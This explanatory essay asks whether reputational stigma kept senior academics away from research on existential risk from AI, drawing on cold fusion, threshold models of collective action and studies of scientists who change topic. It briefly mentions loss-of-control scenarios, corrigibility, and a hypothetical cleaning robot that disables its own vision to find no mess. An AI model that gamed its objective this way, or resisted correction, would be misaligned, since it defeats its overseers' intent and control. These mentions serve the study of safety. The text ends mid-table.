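# The reputational cost to academics of working on existential risk from AI

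## What the claim is and how academic reputation works

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and comparable loss of human control over the future. A few philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the middle of the twentieth century, and since about 2000 some have worked on it full time. For most of that period, few senior academics joined them. Researchers who raised the subject often reported that colleagues mocked or politely ignored them. This suggests that senior academics may have stayed away because working on the problem, or even speaking of it, damaged a scientist's reputation, which scientists depend on for nearly everything else. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because people avoid topics for many more ordinary reasons, and professors rarely record why they never took up a subject.

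### Existential risk, alignment and safety

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the result of such research, a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems, whether from misuse or malfunction. The part of the field closest to existential risk concerns loss of control scenarios, which the report defines in a separate glossary entry as ones where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

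A researcher could spend a career on AI safety without raising human extinction, because much of the field's work doesn't depend on it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of failure they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that causes a classifier to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior". Its leading examples are papers on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off) and on agents that can rewrite their own code, both of which have long worried people who fear extinction. The proportions partly reflect the review's method, since it searched for words such as "safe" and "robust" and left out the online forums where much writing on alignment appeared.

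Researchers can also present the same technical problem with or without the frightening reason for studying it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems using an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective mentions only the mess, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. Within ten years, two of them were speaking publicly of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction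 warning*, quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The 2016 paper doesn't show whether Amodei and Christiano later changed their minds as the technology advanced, believed, as they wrote, that precise problems make for better research, or expected colleagues to be more willing to read about everyday accidents.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by contrast, Critch and Krueger (2020) chose twenty-nine research directions for their relevance to human extinction. At the time, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

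### A short chronology

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the study of existential risk as a unified field to the early 2000s and describes its first wave as transhumanist, meaning that its members hoped to transform the human condition through technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) notes that the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to human survival himself, placed the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Neural networks began to advance rapidly in 2012, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014, and money and researchers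 followed. In 2023 hundreds of scientists signed public statements about the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned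 favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### How standing turns into a career

The reputational cost of working on a topic is the esteem a researcher loses among peers by taking it up, and any jobs, grants or students lost as a result. People in the same field decide who gets a job, score grant proposals, referee papers and tell students where to apply. Hiring committees rely on letters of recommendation, and grant panels consider whether the applicant has a record of good work on sensible questions. Able doctoral students look for a supervisor whose name will help them find posts. Because students do much of the daily work of a research group, a professor who cannot attract them publishes less, which makes the next grant harder to win.

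In principle, a researcher's reputation should not affect how their paper is read. The sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, and *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* connects that norm with the demand for anonymous reviewing. Merton and Harriet Zuckerman also described the Matthew effect, the tendency of high-status researchers to receive disproportionate rewards. *Pandora's Box* describes a test of it by a group at the University of Innsbruck, who asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some neither. Of the people who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's, and the version under Smith's name got the highest marks.

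It is unclear how far this generalises. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found that these had only weak effects on the ratings. The results need not conflict, since a laureate's name presumably counts for more than an author's country or university. But *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, a study of computer systems conferences, notes that controlled experiments on reviewers' bias are few and can reach incompatible conclusions.

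A larger gap in these experiments is that they vary the author's standing and hold the topic fixed, whereas stigma is disapproval of a topic or view itself, whatever the quality of the work. They therefore don't test the case that matters here, a respected author writing on a suspect subject. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers* lists bias against studies that challenge conventional wisdom among critics' complaints about peer review. That bias is closer to stigma, but a complaint doesn't measure it. The big machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which helps unknown authors but doesn't hide that a paper is about extinction.

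What a researcher stands to lose depends on rank. A doctoral student has few papers and needs one supervisor's consent and a warm letter, so may never start on a topic the supervisor thinks is silly. But the student has also put little time into an academic career and can leave for a company. The risk is probably greatest for a professor who does not yet have tenure, a permanent post that universities usually grant after several years on the judgement of senior colleagues and outside referees. She has a deadline and does not control who writes about her, and one or two scornful letters can seriously harm her case. A tenured professor keeps the job whatever colleagues think, but can still lose grants, students, invitations and the respect of longtime colleagues.

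Most senior scientists have tenure, so fear of losing their jobs cannot explain much of their absence from work on existential risk from AI. Tenure could still have shaped their choices indirectly. Someone who spends fifteen years on respectable topics to win a permanent post ends up with the skills, collaborators and tastes that go with those topics. And a professor willing to risk her own reputation may hesitate to risk a student's, since the student will soon need a job.

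### Four different acts

Colleagues may react differently to different ways of taking AI risk seriously. Technical safety work, such as research on how to stop a cleaning robot from causing damage, can be judged by the ordinary standards of machine learning, so it probably does little to harm a researcher's reputation. Papers on extinction scenarios present the disputed outcome on the first page, so a hostile colleague can call them speculation without reading further.

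Signing a public statement takes a minute and requires no research, but it ties the signatory's name to a view. The harm to each person's reputation probably falls as more people sign. The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* by saying that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and it kept the text short to make this easier.

Campaigning for a slowdown is different again, because campaigners ask colleagues to give up funding, partnerships with companies, and jobs for their students. Colleagues may resent a campaigner for this and still think the risk is respectable to discuss, so hostility to campaigners is poor evidence that the topic is stigmatized. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

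The reputational explanation has a weak point, because talking about extinction and doing alignment research are separate acts. If a scientist can do alignment research under the heading of robustness or reward design, a stigma on extinction should have stopped her only from talking about extinction. The explanation holds only if the stigma spread to the words "safety" and "alignment", or to the people who used them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe a similar effect as a potential drawback of tying AI safety to existential risk. They warn that it may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may provoke resistance among those who reject the predictions. But they reviewed papers, so they could not count people who stayed away.

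### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that senior scientists would have worked on alignment research if it hadn't threatened their reputations. This is hard to test because stories of mockery can show that the work harmed reputations, but not that the harm kept anyone away. A professor with no interest in the subject would have stayed away anyway.

If reputational cost was the main cause, academics should express much more concern in private than in public, and anonymous answers should be gloomier than signed ones. The same work should be better received without the word "extinction". Prizewinners and retired professors, who have least to lose, should speak first, and others should follow once respected figures have made the subject safe, even without new evidence or money. The strong form of this account is the philosopher Huw Price's "reputation trap", in which a topic is so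 disreputable that taking it seriously discredits a scientist, and the evidence goes unexamined. Coxon alleged a gap between private and public speech in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear elsewhere, but he was describing companies, and only as they were in 2026.

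The simplest rival explanation is that scientists thought the risk was remote. If so, their public and anonymous answers should agree, and they should change direction when AI systems improve, regardless of what their colleagues say. According to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of surveyed researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most, and the share was the same in universities as in industry. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. Both findings fit sincere disbelief, although researchers who did believe may also have been more likely to leave universities for the companies.

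A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, is hard to reconcile with this. The median answer for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and few people would call a one-in-twenty chance of that remote. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that someone who gives a probability in a survey may not treat the outcome as a real possibility at any other time, and that many machine-learning researchers don't consider literal extinction at all. If that is right, survey numbers overstate how many scientists were ever candidates for the work.

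Other scientists may have accepted that the risk was real but found no tractable problem to work on. If so, researchers should have entered the field as it developed questions that a student could answer in a year and systems for testing the answers. The history fits this fairly well. Burden and colleagues describe work before 2014 as largely theoretical and later work as increasingly empirical, with test environments in which standard algorithms failed simple safety tasks.

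If a lack of skills kept academics out of the field, we would expect a similar pattern, but different people would join. Early researchers drew on decision theory and philosophy, which few machine-learning professors had studied, so those professors should have started to join when the experiments began to use neural networks. Training programmes should also increase the number of researchers, even where opinions don't change.

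If senior scientists stay out of AI risk research mainly because they prefer their own work, they should be about equally slow to enter any new topic, even one that everyone admires, and a generous grant should move few of them. Better offers from companies should instead leave universities short of alignment researchers and companies well supplied with them, often doing the same research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors, four of whom worked at Google or OpenAI, and a count of professors would miss those four.

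In 2020, Critch and Krueger gave four reasons for the shortage of technical writing on extinction. They argued that the problem involves too many present and future stakeholders for a single researcher to pursue easily, that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do, and that authors found it easier to explain relevant work through smaller, present-day applications. Their fourth reason, the only one plainly about reputation, was that science fiction had popularised the subject first, which deterred "some" academics.

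The explanations also reinforce one another. A topic that few respectable people work on will have few textbooks, worked-out problems or teachers, so a scientist who says truthfully that she lacked the skills, or saw nothing tractable, may be describing an indirect effect of stigma. Stigma can also affect belief, since a busy scientist can reasonably treat the scorn of good colleagues as evidence about an argument she has no time to read. But some of those colleagues will have read the arguments and found them poor, and to an outsider their judgment looks much like scorn from people who haven't. Telling the two apart requires observing how people react to the topic before they have weighed the arguments.

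## Why a topic can become disreputable, in theory

In 2012 Huw Price was helping to plan a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He remarked to Martin Rees, a fellow founder, that some of the dangers it would study had a poor reputation, calling them "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined. Price (2022) tells this story in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, where he also uses the case of cold fusion to explain how a reputation trap forms. Cold fusion is the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy near room temperature.

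### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. If they were right, the world would have a new source of cheap, clean energy. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed.

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) recount in *Gatekeeping* how quickly opinion hardened against cold fusion. On 1 May physicists from Caltech attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy advised against any special funding. A year after the announcement, the editor of *Nature* wrote a farewell to the subject, and in the same issue his colleague David Lindley wondered whether mockery and "a little unqualified vituperation" would have ended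 it sooner. In 1994 the Caltech physicist David Goodstein described cold fusion as a pariah field with almost no communication with respectable science.

Fleischmann and Pons were partly responsible for cold fusion's bad reputation. They went to the press first, left out details that other laboratories needed, and made a mistake in a radiation measurement. But because those details were missing, most of the "failed replications" of 1989 were improvised and somewhat different experiments. Messinger and colleagues therefore think that critics dismissed cold fusion too early and very probably rejected some interesting science. Their judgment deserves less weight because two of the three work on cold fusion with US government money, and they call their own history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. As late as 2021, the government agency that now funds such work acknowledged that no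 widely accepted experiment could produce the effect on demand.

### How the trap closes

Price's argument doesn't require cold fusion to be real. It begins with ordinary doubt, when a surprising claim fails its early tests and scientists reasonably stop believing it. At this point, a good new experiment could still change their minds.

Then prominent people add contempt. Price calls words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience" epistemic slurs because they express disdain for a person as well as doubt about a claim. Even people who can't judge the experiment can repeat these words.

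The contempt then spreads to anyone who takes the topic seriously, including someone who only wants to check it. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Rob Duncan, a specialist in measuring energy and vice chancellor for research at the University of Missouri, to inspect a cold fusion laboratory in Israel. He arrived sceptical and left convinced that the excess heat was real. An angry Ivy League professor then contacted him, refused to go through the data, and spoke of "you charlatans". Duncan said afterwards that his scientific reputation, at least with this man, had been stronger before the programme.

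Once scientists have seen a colleague's reputation suffer for working on a topic, the careful ones avoid it, and the research gets worse without them. Goodstein noticed that cold fusion papers no longer reached refereed journals, so they missed the criticism that science depends on. The researchers who remained felt besieged and were reluctant to criticise one another, and crackpots flourished among them. Funding also ran short, so nobody could do the rigorous experiments that might have attracted more of it.

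By this stage, researchers struggle to get good evidence taken seriously. In December 1993, Goodstein watched his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, a respected Italian physicist, tell the physics faculty at the University of Rome that new experiments had resolved the main criticisms of 1989. The senior professors listened politely, but Goodstein thought they left feeling only sad that such a fine scientist had not given up his obsession.

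Price's main complaint is that the reasoning has become circular. Scientists ignore a new positive result because it concerns cold fusion, which they "know" to be pseudoscience, and they know this because attempts to reproduce it failed decades ago. But a new positive result ought to reopen the question. Price adds that the trap is hard to challenge, because anyone who asks whether a topic was wrongly dismissed is suspected of sympathizing with the people who work on it.

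Existential risk from AI fits this pattern only in part. It had no failed experiment, and its bad reputation seems to have come from science fiction and from the futurists who first took it up. The stage of reasonable, evidence-based rejection is therefore missing, or at least much less distinct. The later stages could still have occurred. A computer scientist might have concluded that the problem was not serious because no serious colleague worked on it, and the next person could then have taken her absence as further evidence. But the AI trap should have been easier to escape, because anyone could watch AI systems improve, whereas Scaramuzzi's colleagues could learn of the new results only by trusting him, which they no longer did.

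### Two kinds of error

A reputation trap matters most where wrongly dismissing a claim does far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Price takes this point from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

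Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a proper investigation of a strange claim costs $10 million. If the claim is an ordinary scientific one, wrongly dismissing it might cost $20 million by delaying a useful discovery for some years. The investigation is then worth paying for only if the claim has at least an even chance of being true. Now suppose the claim is a warning of a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage, and that the investigation would prevent it. The break-even chance drops to one in a thousand. Even a scientist who was 99% sure the warning was mistaken would have good reason to want it investigated.

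The answer also depends on whether investigating would help. If the investigation would prevent the disaster only one time in a hundred, the break-even chance rises again, to one in ten.

Price argues that critics of cold fusion put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The Department of Energy's panel found no convincing evidence that the phenomenon would yield useful energy. He and his co-authors argue that, with so much at stake, the panel should have asked for convincing evidence that there was nothing there. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) makes the same criticism of a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. His example of an ignored low-probability warning is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 when seals in its booster rockets failed. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. When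 the physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, they estimated it at about one in 100.

This asymmetry holds for society as a whole, but an individual scientist may face the opposite one. She suffers the consequences personally if she champions a false alarm, but if she dismisses a true one, she shares the error with nearly everyone she knows, and the public is harmed. Lindley unintentionally illustrated this when he observed that Lord Kelvin's wrong dismissal of geology and Ernest Rutherford's wrong dismissal of atomic power had not noticeably harmed either man's stature.

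### The case for scorn

Stigma is useful, as Price acknowledges. Reputation is a form of quality control in science, and far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. Asking able colleagues about an idea is much quicker than reading the literature and usually gives the same answer.

Lowering the bar for disasters creates a problem, because somebody can allege a small chance of disaster from almost anything. If there were 2,000 warnings like the one with a break-even chance of one in a thousand, and one of them were true, investigating them all would cost $20 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage. If there were only 500, investigating them would cost $5 billion and prevent the same damage. But nobody can tell by inspection whether a strange claim has one chance in 500 or one in 2,000 of being true. A person who wants attention can also enlarge the alleged disaster, which lowers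 the bar without adding any evidence. Price himself suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one flight in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. It would be hard to show that any powerful new technology is that safe.

He replies that decision-makers should listen to experts, and that those worried about AI in 2023 included some of the field's leading scientists. This is reasonable, but it again uses reputation to filter warnings. Price wanted the Cambridge centre to act as a "reputational counterweight", lending the university's name and those of its supporters to neglected risks, but this too helps only the warnings that well-regarded people choose to sponsor. His reply is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a trap, because if eminent scientists were voicing the concern by 2023, the topic was not then disreputable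 in the way cold fusion had been.

False alarms also do harm beyond the money they waste. Messinger and colleagues offer a charitable explanation for *Nature*'s hostility to cold fusion in 1989. Critics had already attacked the journal for printing work on extrasensory perception and, only nine months earlier, experiments that seemed to support homeopathy. A long, fruitless public search for cold fusion would have damaged the credibility of science, which scientists need when they have a better-founded warning to give.

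Many critics had also examined the evidence for cold fusion and found it weak. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, answered Price by pointing out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion ought to produce. Messinger and colleagues mention dozens of reports of unusual radiation, including gamma rays, but concede that most were sporadic or impossible to reproduce. Price found that the people who argued with him accepted his principle about errors with serious consequences, but put the odds that cold fusion was real far below 5%, the level at which he thought everyone should agree to investigate.

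In 2011 Price and a physicist friend compared two unlikely claims from Italy. A team of respectable physicists had apparently measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer with a chequered past, said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The friend trusted the team because of its standing. Price thought Rossi's claim was less improbable, because it needed only an undiscovered route to energy that everyone knew was there. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened optical cable, so the friend had been wrong to rely on reputation. But by 2019 Price had conceded that Rossi had not delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty. Price also lost several bets that either Rossi or a rival company would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In Rossi's case, Price would have done better to judge the claim by the man's reputation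 than by his own reading of the physics.

### One researcher's choice

A simple inequality shows how these pressures act on a single person. A researcher takes up a topic if

V + M > q(n) × L

where the symbols mean the following:

- V is what the work itself is worth to her, compared with the best other project she could do. It includes her curiosity and any good she expects the work to do.
- M is the extra money the topic brings, such as a grant she could not otherwise get.
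- n is the number of respected colleagues who already work on the topic openly.
- q(n) is the chance that her peers will hold the topic against her when n such colleagues have joined. It falls as n rises.
- L is what she loses if they do, in posts, grants, students and esteem.

V, M and L are in the same units, so the right-hand side is her expected reputational loss.

Suppose that L is 10 and q(n) is 1/(n + 2). The chance of trouble is then one in two for the first person to join, one in three for the second and one in four for the third, so their expected losses are 5, about 3.3 and 2.5. A researcher for whom V is 3 and M is zero stays out until two others have joined, but a grant that raised M to 3 would lead her to join first. The break-even payment is q(n) × L − V. This example doesn't show whether real funders ever offered close to that amount.

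The rival explanations fit into the same inequality. A scientist who thinks the risk is remote, or sees nothing useful to do about it, has a V of zero or less, so without extra money she would stay out even if there were no stigma. V may also rise as others join, because they write the textbooks and build the tools. So when many researchers suddenly take up a topic, an observer can't tell from the numbers alone whether the stigma fell or the work became easier.

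Researchers probably took up cold fusion again partly because Google's involvement had made it safer for their reputations. Google secretly funded about a dozen projects from 2015, and in 2019 the researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of the effect. The next year the European Union gave two cold fusion projects almost €10 million between them, and the public description of one cited Google's involvement. A US Navy group also said the Google paper led it to start work, though its chief scientist said that others had considered the work a "career ender". A new discovery cannot explain the renewed interest, since Google's teams had found no cold fusion. But they did argue that nobody had yet created the right conditions for a fair test, and the need for clean energy was growing, so Google's name was not the only attraction.

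The value of n depends on which researchers are counted. Fifty philosophers working on existential risk may do nothing to protect the reputation of a machine learning professor, whose grants and students depend on other computer scientists. The loss L also varies with the act, such as publishing a technical paper or calling for a slowdown. Studies of scientists' careers can provide rough estimates of such losses, at least in other fields.

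### Private belief and public silence

People can also fall into pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. For example, most professors in a department might worry about AI while none mentions it. Each knows that she is silent out of caution, but assumes that the others are silent because they aren't worried. She therefore overestimates q(n) and says nothing, which misleads her colleagues in turn. Publishing an anonymous poll of the department might be enough to end this. Only surveys can settle whether AI researchers misread each other in this way.

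A group can stay silent even when everyone knows what everyone else thinks. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), shows how this can happen in a model where people watch what others do. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits of acting, as she sees them, begin to exceed the drawbacks. In the inequality above, the threshold is the smallest n that makes the left side larger than the right.

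Ten professors might differ in how many other signatures they need to see before signing a public statement about AI risk. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first professor signs, which is enough for the second to sign, and their two signatures are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have signed.

Suppose the second professor is slightly more cautious and needs to see two signatures instead of one before she signs, while everyone else stays the same. The boldest professor still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the statement stays at one name. The table shows how many professors would be willing to have their names on the statement at each stage.

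| Signatures so far | Willing, original group | Willing, after the one change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

People keep signing as long as more are willing to sign than have signed. In the changed group, signing stops at one because the only person willing has already signed. Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. His own example was a possible riot among 100 people in a square, and it had the same two outcomes, in which either all 100 riot or only one person breaks a window.

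The two departments are almost identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6 signatures. Yet a journalist would report that the whole faculty had raised the alarm in one, and that in the other a lone eccentric had done so while sensible colleagues declined to join. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Even a group that is keener on average may not act. If all ten professors would sign as soon as one other person had, they would be far keener than either of these groups, but none of them would sign because nobody would go first.

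Public behaviour can therefore change suddenly without a change in private belief. In the stalled department, one more signature from a visitor or a newly hired colleague would lead everybody else to sign, though nobody had learned anything new about AI. An organiser could get the same result by collecting names in confidence and publishing them together. But the model doesn't show that beliefs stayed the same in any real case. New evidence also lowers people's thresholds for signing, and the two processes can look alike from outside. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure private opinion before and after the change. A long list of names is also a poor guide to conviction, because the last to sign may do so mainly to avoid being the one who refused.

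Granovetter did not test his model empirically, and the people in it follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people make occasional mistakes, such as joining a little early. They simulated groups of 100 whose members' thresholds averaged 25% of the group. Without mistakes, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a few mistakes, the groups reached it within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 did so within ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

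This casts some doubt on the idea that AI researchers spent years waiting for a few others to speak. Thousands of people work in machine learning, and in a group that large somebody should have spoken early and prompted the rest, unless most thresholds were high or most people had little they wanted to say. However, speaking early is easier in the simulation than in academic life, because the simulated people see the whole group and can withdraw when they like. A professor mostly sees her own subfield and cannot easily take back a signature.

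### Who should move first

People with little to lose should have low thresholds. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would, and professors without tenure should likewise wait for more colleagues before taking up an unpopular topic. Retired professors are safer still, because they need no more grants and have no students who need jobs. Eminent scientists are protected from the suspicion of incompetence by their record, which should lower q(n).

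Cold fusion partly supports this. Messinger and colleagues name three physicists as the most distinguished people to keep an open mind about it: the Nobel laureates Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. All were over seventy. A prize could also give a scientist leverage. Norman Ramsey, co-chair of the Department of Energy's panel, had just won a Nobel Prize when he threatened to resign unless the final report admitted that nobody had conclusively proved or disproved all the claims. The other co-chair, John Huizenga, thought losing him would damage the report, and the panel agreed to his demand. But Ramsey was asking only for more cautious wording, which is much safer than working on the subject.

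Schwinger did work on cold fusion, and his standing protected him less. When he submitted a theoretical paper to *Physical Review Letters* in August 1989, the referees responded with what he called contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society. His biographers later attributed his interest to sympathy for the underdog, after colleagues had dismissed some of his earlier work. They treated the interest as a fact about Schwinger, with little bearing on whether cold fusion was worth investigating. The professors in Rome had done the same with Scaramuzzi. A respected person who takes up a disreputable topic may raise its standing, but colleagues can instead lower their opinion of the person, and then q(n) hardly changes.

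A famous scientist can also have more to lose. Suppose that an assistant professor has a 50% chance of trouble and would lose 20 units, so her expected loss is 10. The head of a famous laboratory has only a 20% chance of trouble, but he would lose 60 units, counting his grants, his influence and the prospects of the thirty people who work for him. His expected loss is 12, so he should be more cautious than she is. A retired laureate with a 50% chance of trouble but only 4 units left to lose has an expected loss of 2.

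The theory makes a clear prediction about retired academics but an uncertain one about eminent academics who are still working. Colleagues are likely to know this too, and can attribute a retired laureate's warning to age or to having nothing at stake. A mid-career professor may learn more about her own risk from seeing the topic taken up by a rival who has a large laboratory and a grant renewal due next year.

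## What changing topic costs scientists in other fields

Researchers have measured what happens to scientists in other fields who change topic, take risks or study something their colleagues find embarrassing, but nobody has measured what a machine learning professor loses by writing about human extinction. The results from other fields are easy to misread, because a scientist who takes up a disreputable topic is usually penalized both for changing topic and for the new topic's bad reputation.

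A scientist who moves into research on existential risk from AI is at a disadvantage because she is new to it. She knows the literature less well than the people already there, has the wrong equipment and collaborators, and may spend a year on a question that they could have told her was dull. A chemist who moved into malaria research would have the same problems, even though malaria is a respected topic. The bad reputation of AI risk also harms her, and would do so even if she had worked on it all her life. Only this second harm is stigma. In the inequality V + M > q(n) × L, being new lowers V, because work she does badly is worth less to her, while stigma raises the expected loss, q(n) × L.

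Separating the effect of stigma from the effect of being new to a topic requires comparing moves to respectable and disreputable topics that are equally far from a scientist's earlier work. Suppose 7% of a scientist's papers are widely cited when she stays with her usual topic, 4% after she moves to a distant respectable topic, and 3% after she moves to an equally distant disreputable one. Being new then accounts for three percentage points of the drop, and stigma for one. An observer who saw only the move to the disreputable topic would attribute all four points to stigma.

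### The price of being new

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues came closest to a general measure of the penalty for being new to a topic in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). They scored millions of papers and patents by how far each author had moved from their recent work. A paper scored 0 if it cited the same mix of journals as that work and 1 if it cited entirely different journals. About 7% of the papers with the smallest moves reached the top 5% of their field and year by citations, compared with about 2% of those with the largest moves. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it had grown over five decades.

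Stigma can't be the main reason that scientists have less impact when they change topic, because this also happens when they move to respectable topics. The COVID-19 pandemic is the clearest case. Governments, journals and universities all wanted scientists to work on the virus, and many who had never studied a virus did so. Scientists whose previous research was less related to it still had less impact.

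A low citation count is an imperfect sign of worse work, though. Someone who moves leaves behind the people who read and cite her, and her new colleagues may take years to notice her. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought that the paper had neglected the benefits of moving and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. The referee also questioned using journals as a proxy for fields. By that measure, a machine learning researcher who began citing philosophy journals would seem to have moved a long way even if her methods hadn't changed.

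*Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' earlier and later work and found a contrary result: those who had changed direction most had also gained most in average citations. Both findings could be true. A scientist's first papers after a move may do badly even if later ones do well. People who moved and failed may have stopped publishing, which would exclude them from any comparison that needs both early and late papers. And scientists whose early work went unnoticed had more reason to leave and more room to improve.

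The penalty for changing discipline begins as early as doctoral admissions. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a doctorate outside their own discipline are less likely to be admitted. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to do exceptional work. These results seem to reflect mostly a lack of training or of perceived fit. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. The letter may provide evidence of the applicant's preparation, or it may simply reassure the committee that someone in its own field supports her.

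In 2010, a philosophy graduate who wanted to study existential risk from AI in a computer science department would have struggled to find a computer scientist who published on the subject and could write her a recommendation letter. This would have put her at a disadvantage even if nobody on the admissions committee looked down on the topic.

### Why safe work is so common

A scientist can also take a risk without leaving her field, by trying something nobody has tried. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied this in biomedical chemistry, using almost 6.5 million abstracts from the MEDLINE database. They counted two chemicals as linked when both appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated known ones. Another 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved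 a chemical that hadn't appeared before.

These proportions barely changed over the period, even though the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of the untried links were presumably not worth testing, but Foster and his co-authors still concluded that chemists were failing to take full advantage of the opportunities open to them.

The riskier articles drew more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more. Whether the risk was worth taking depends on how often such projects fail, which can't be determined from published articles alone. Foster and colleagues instead calculated how often the projects would have to succeed to justify the risk. If a scientist wants only citations, her expected reward is the chance of getting a publishable result times the average number of citations it brings. A project that introduces a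 new chemical must therefore succeed at least 8.38/12.90, or 65%, as often as a safe one to match its expected reward. The success rate for safe projects in the table, 90%, is an assumption made for illustration.

| Project | Average citations | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 90% (assumed) |
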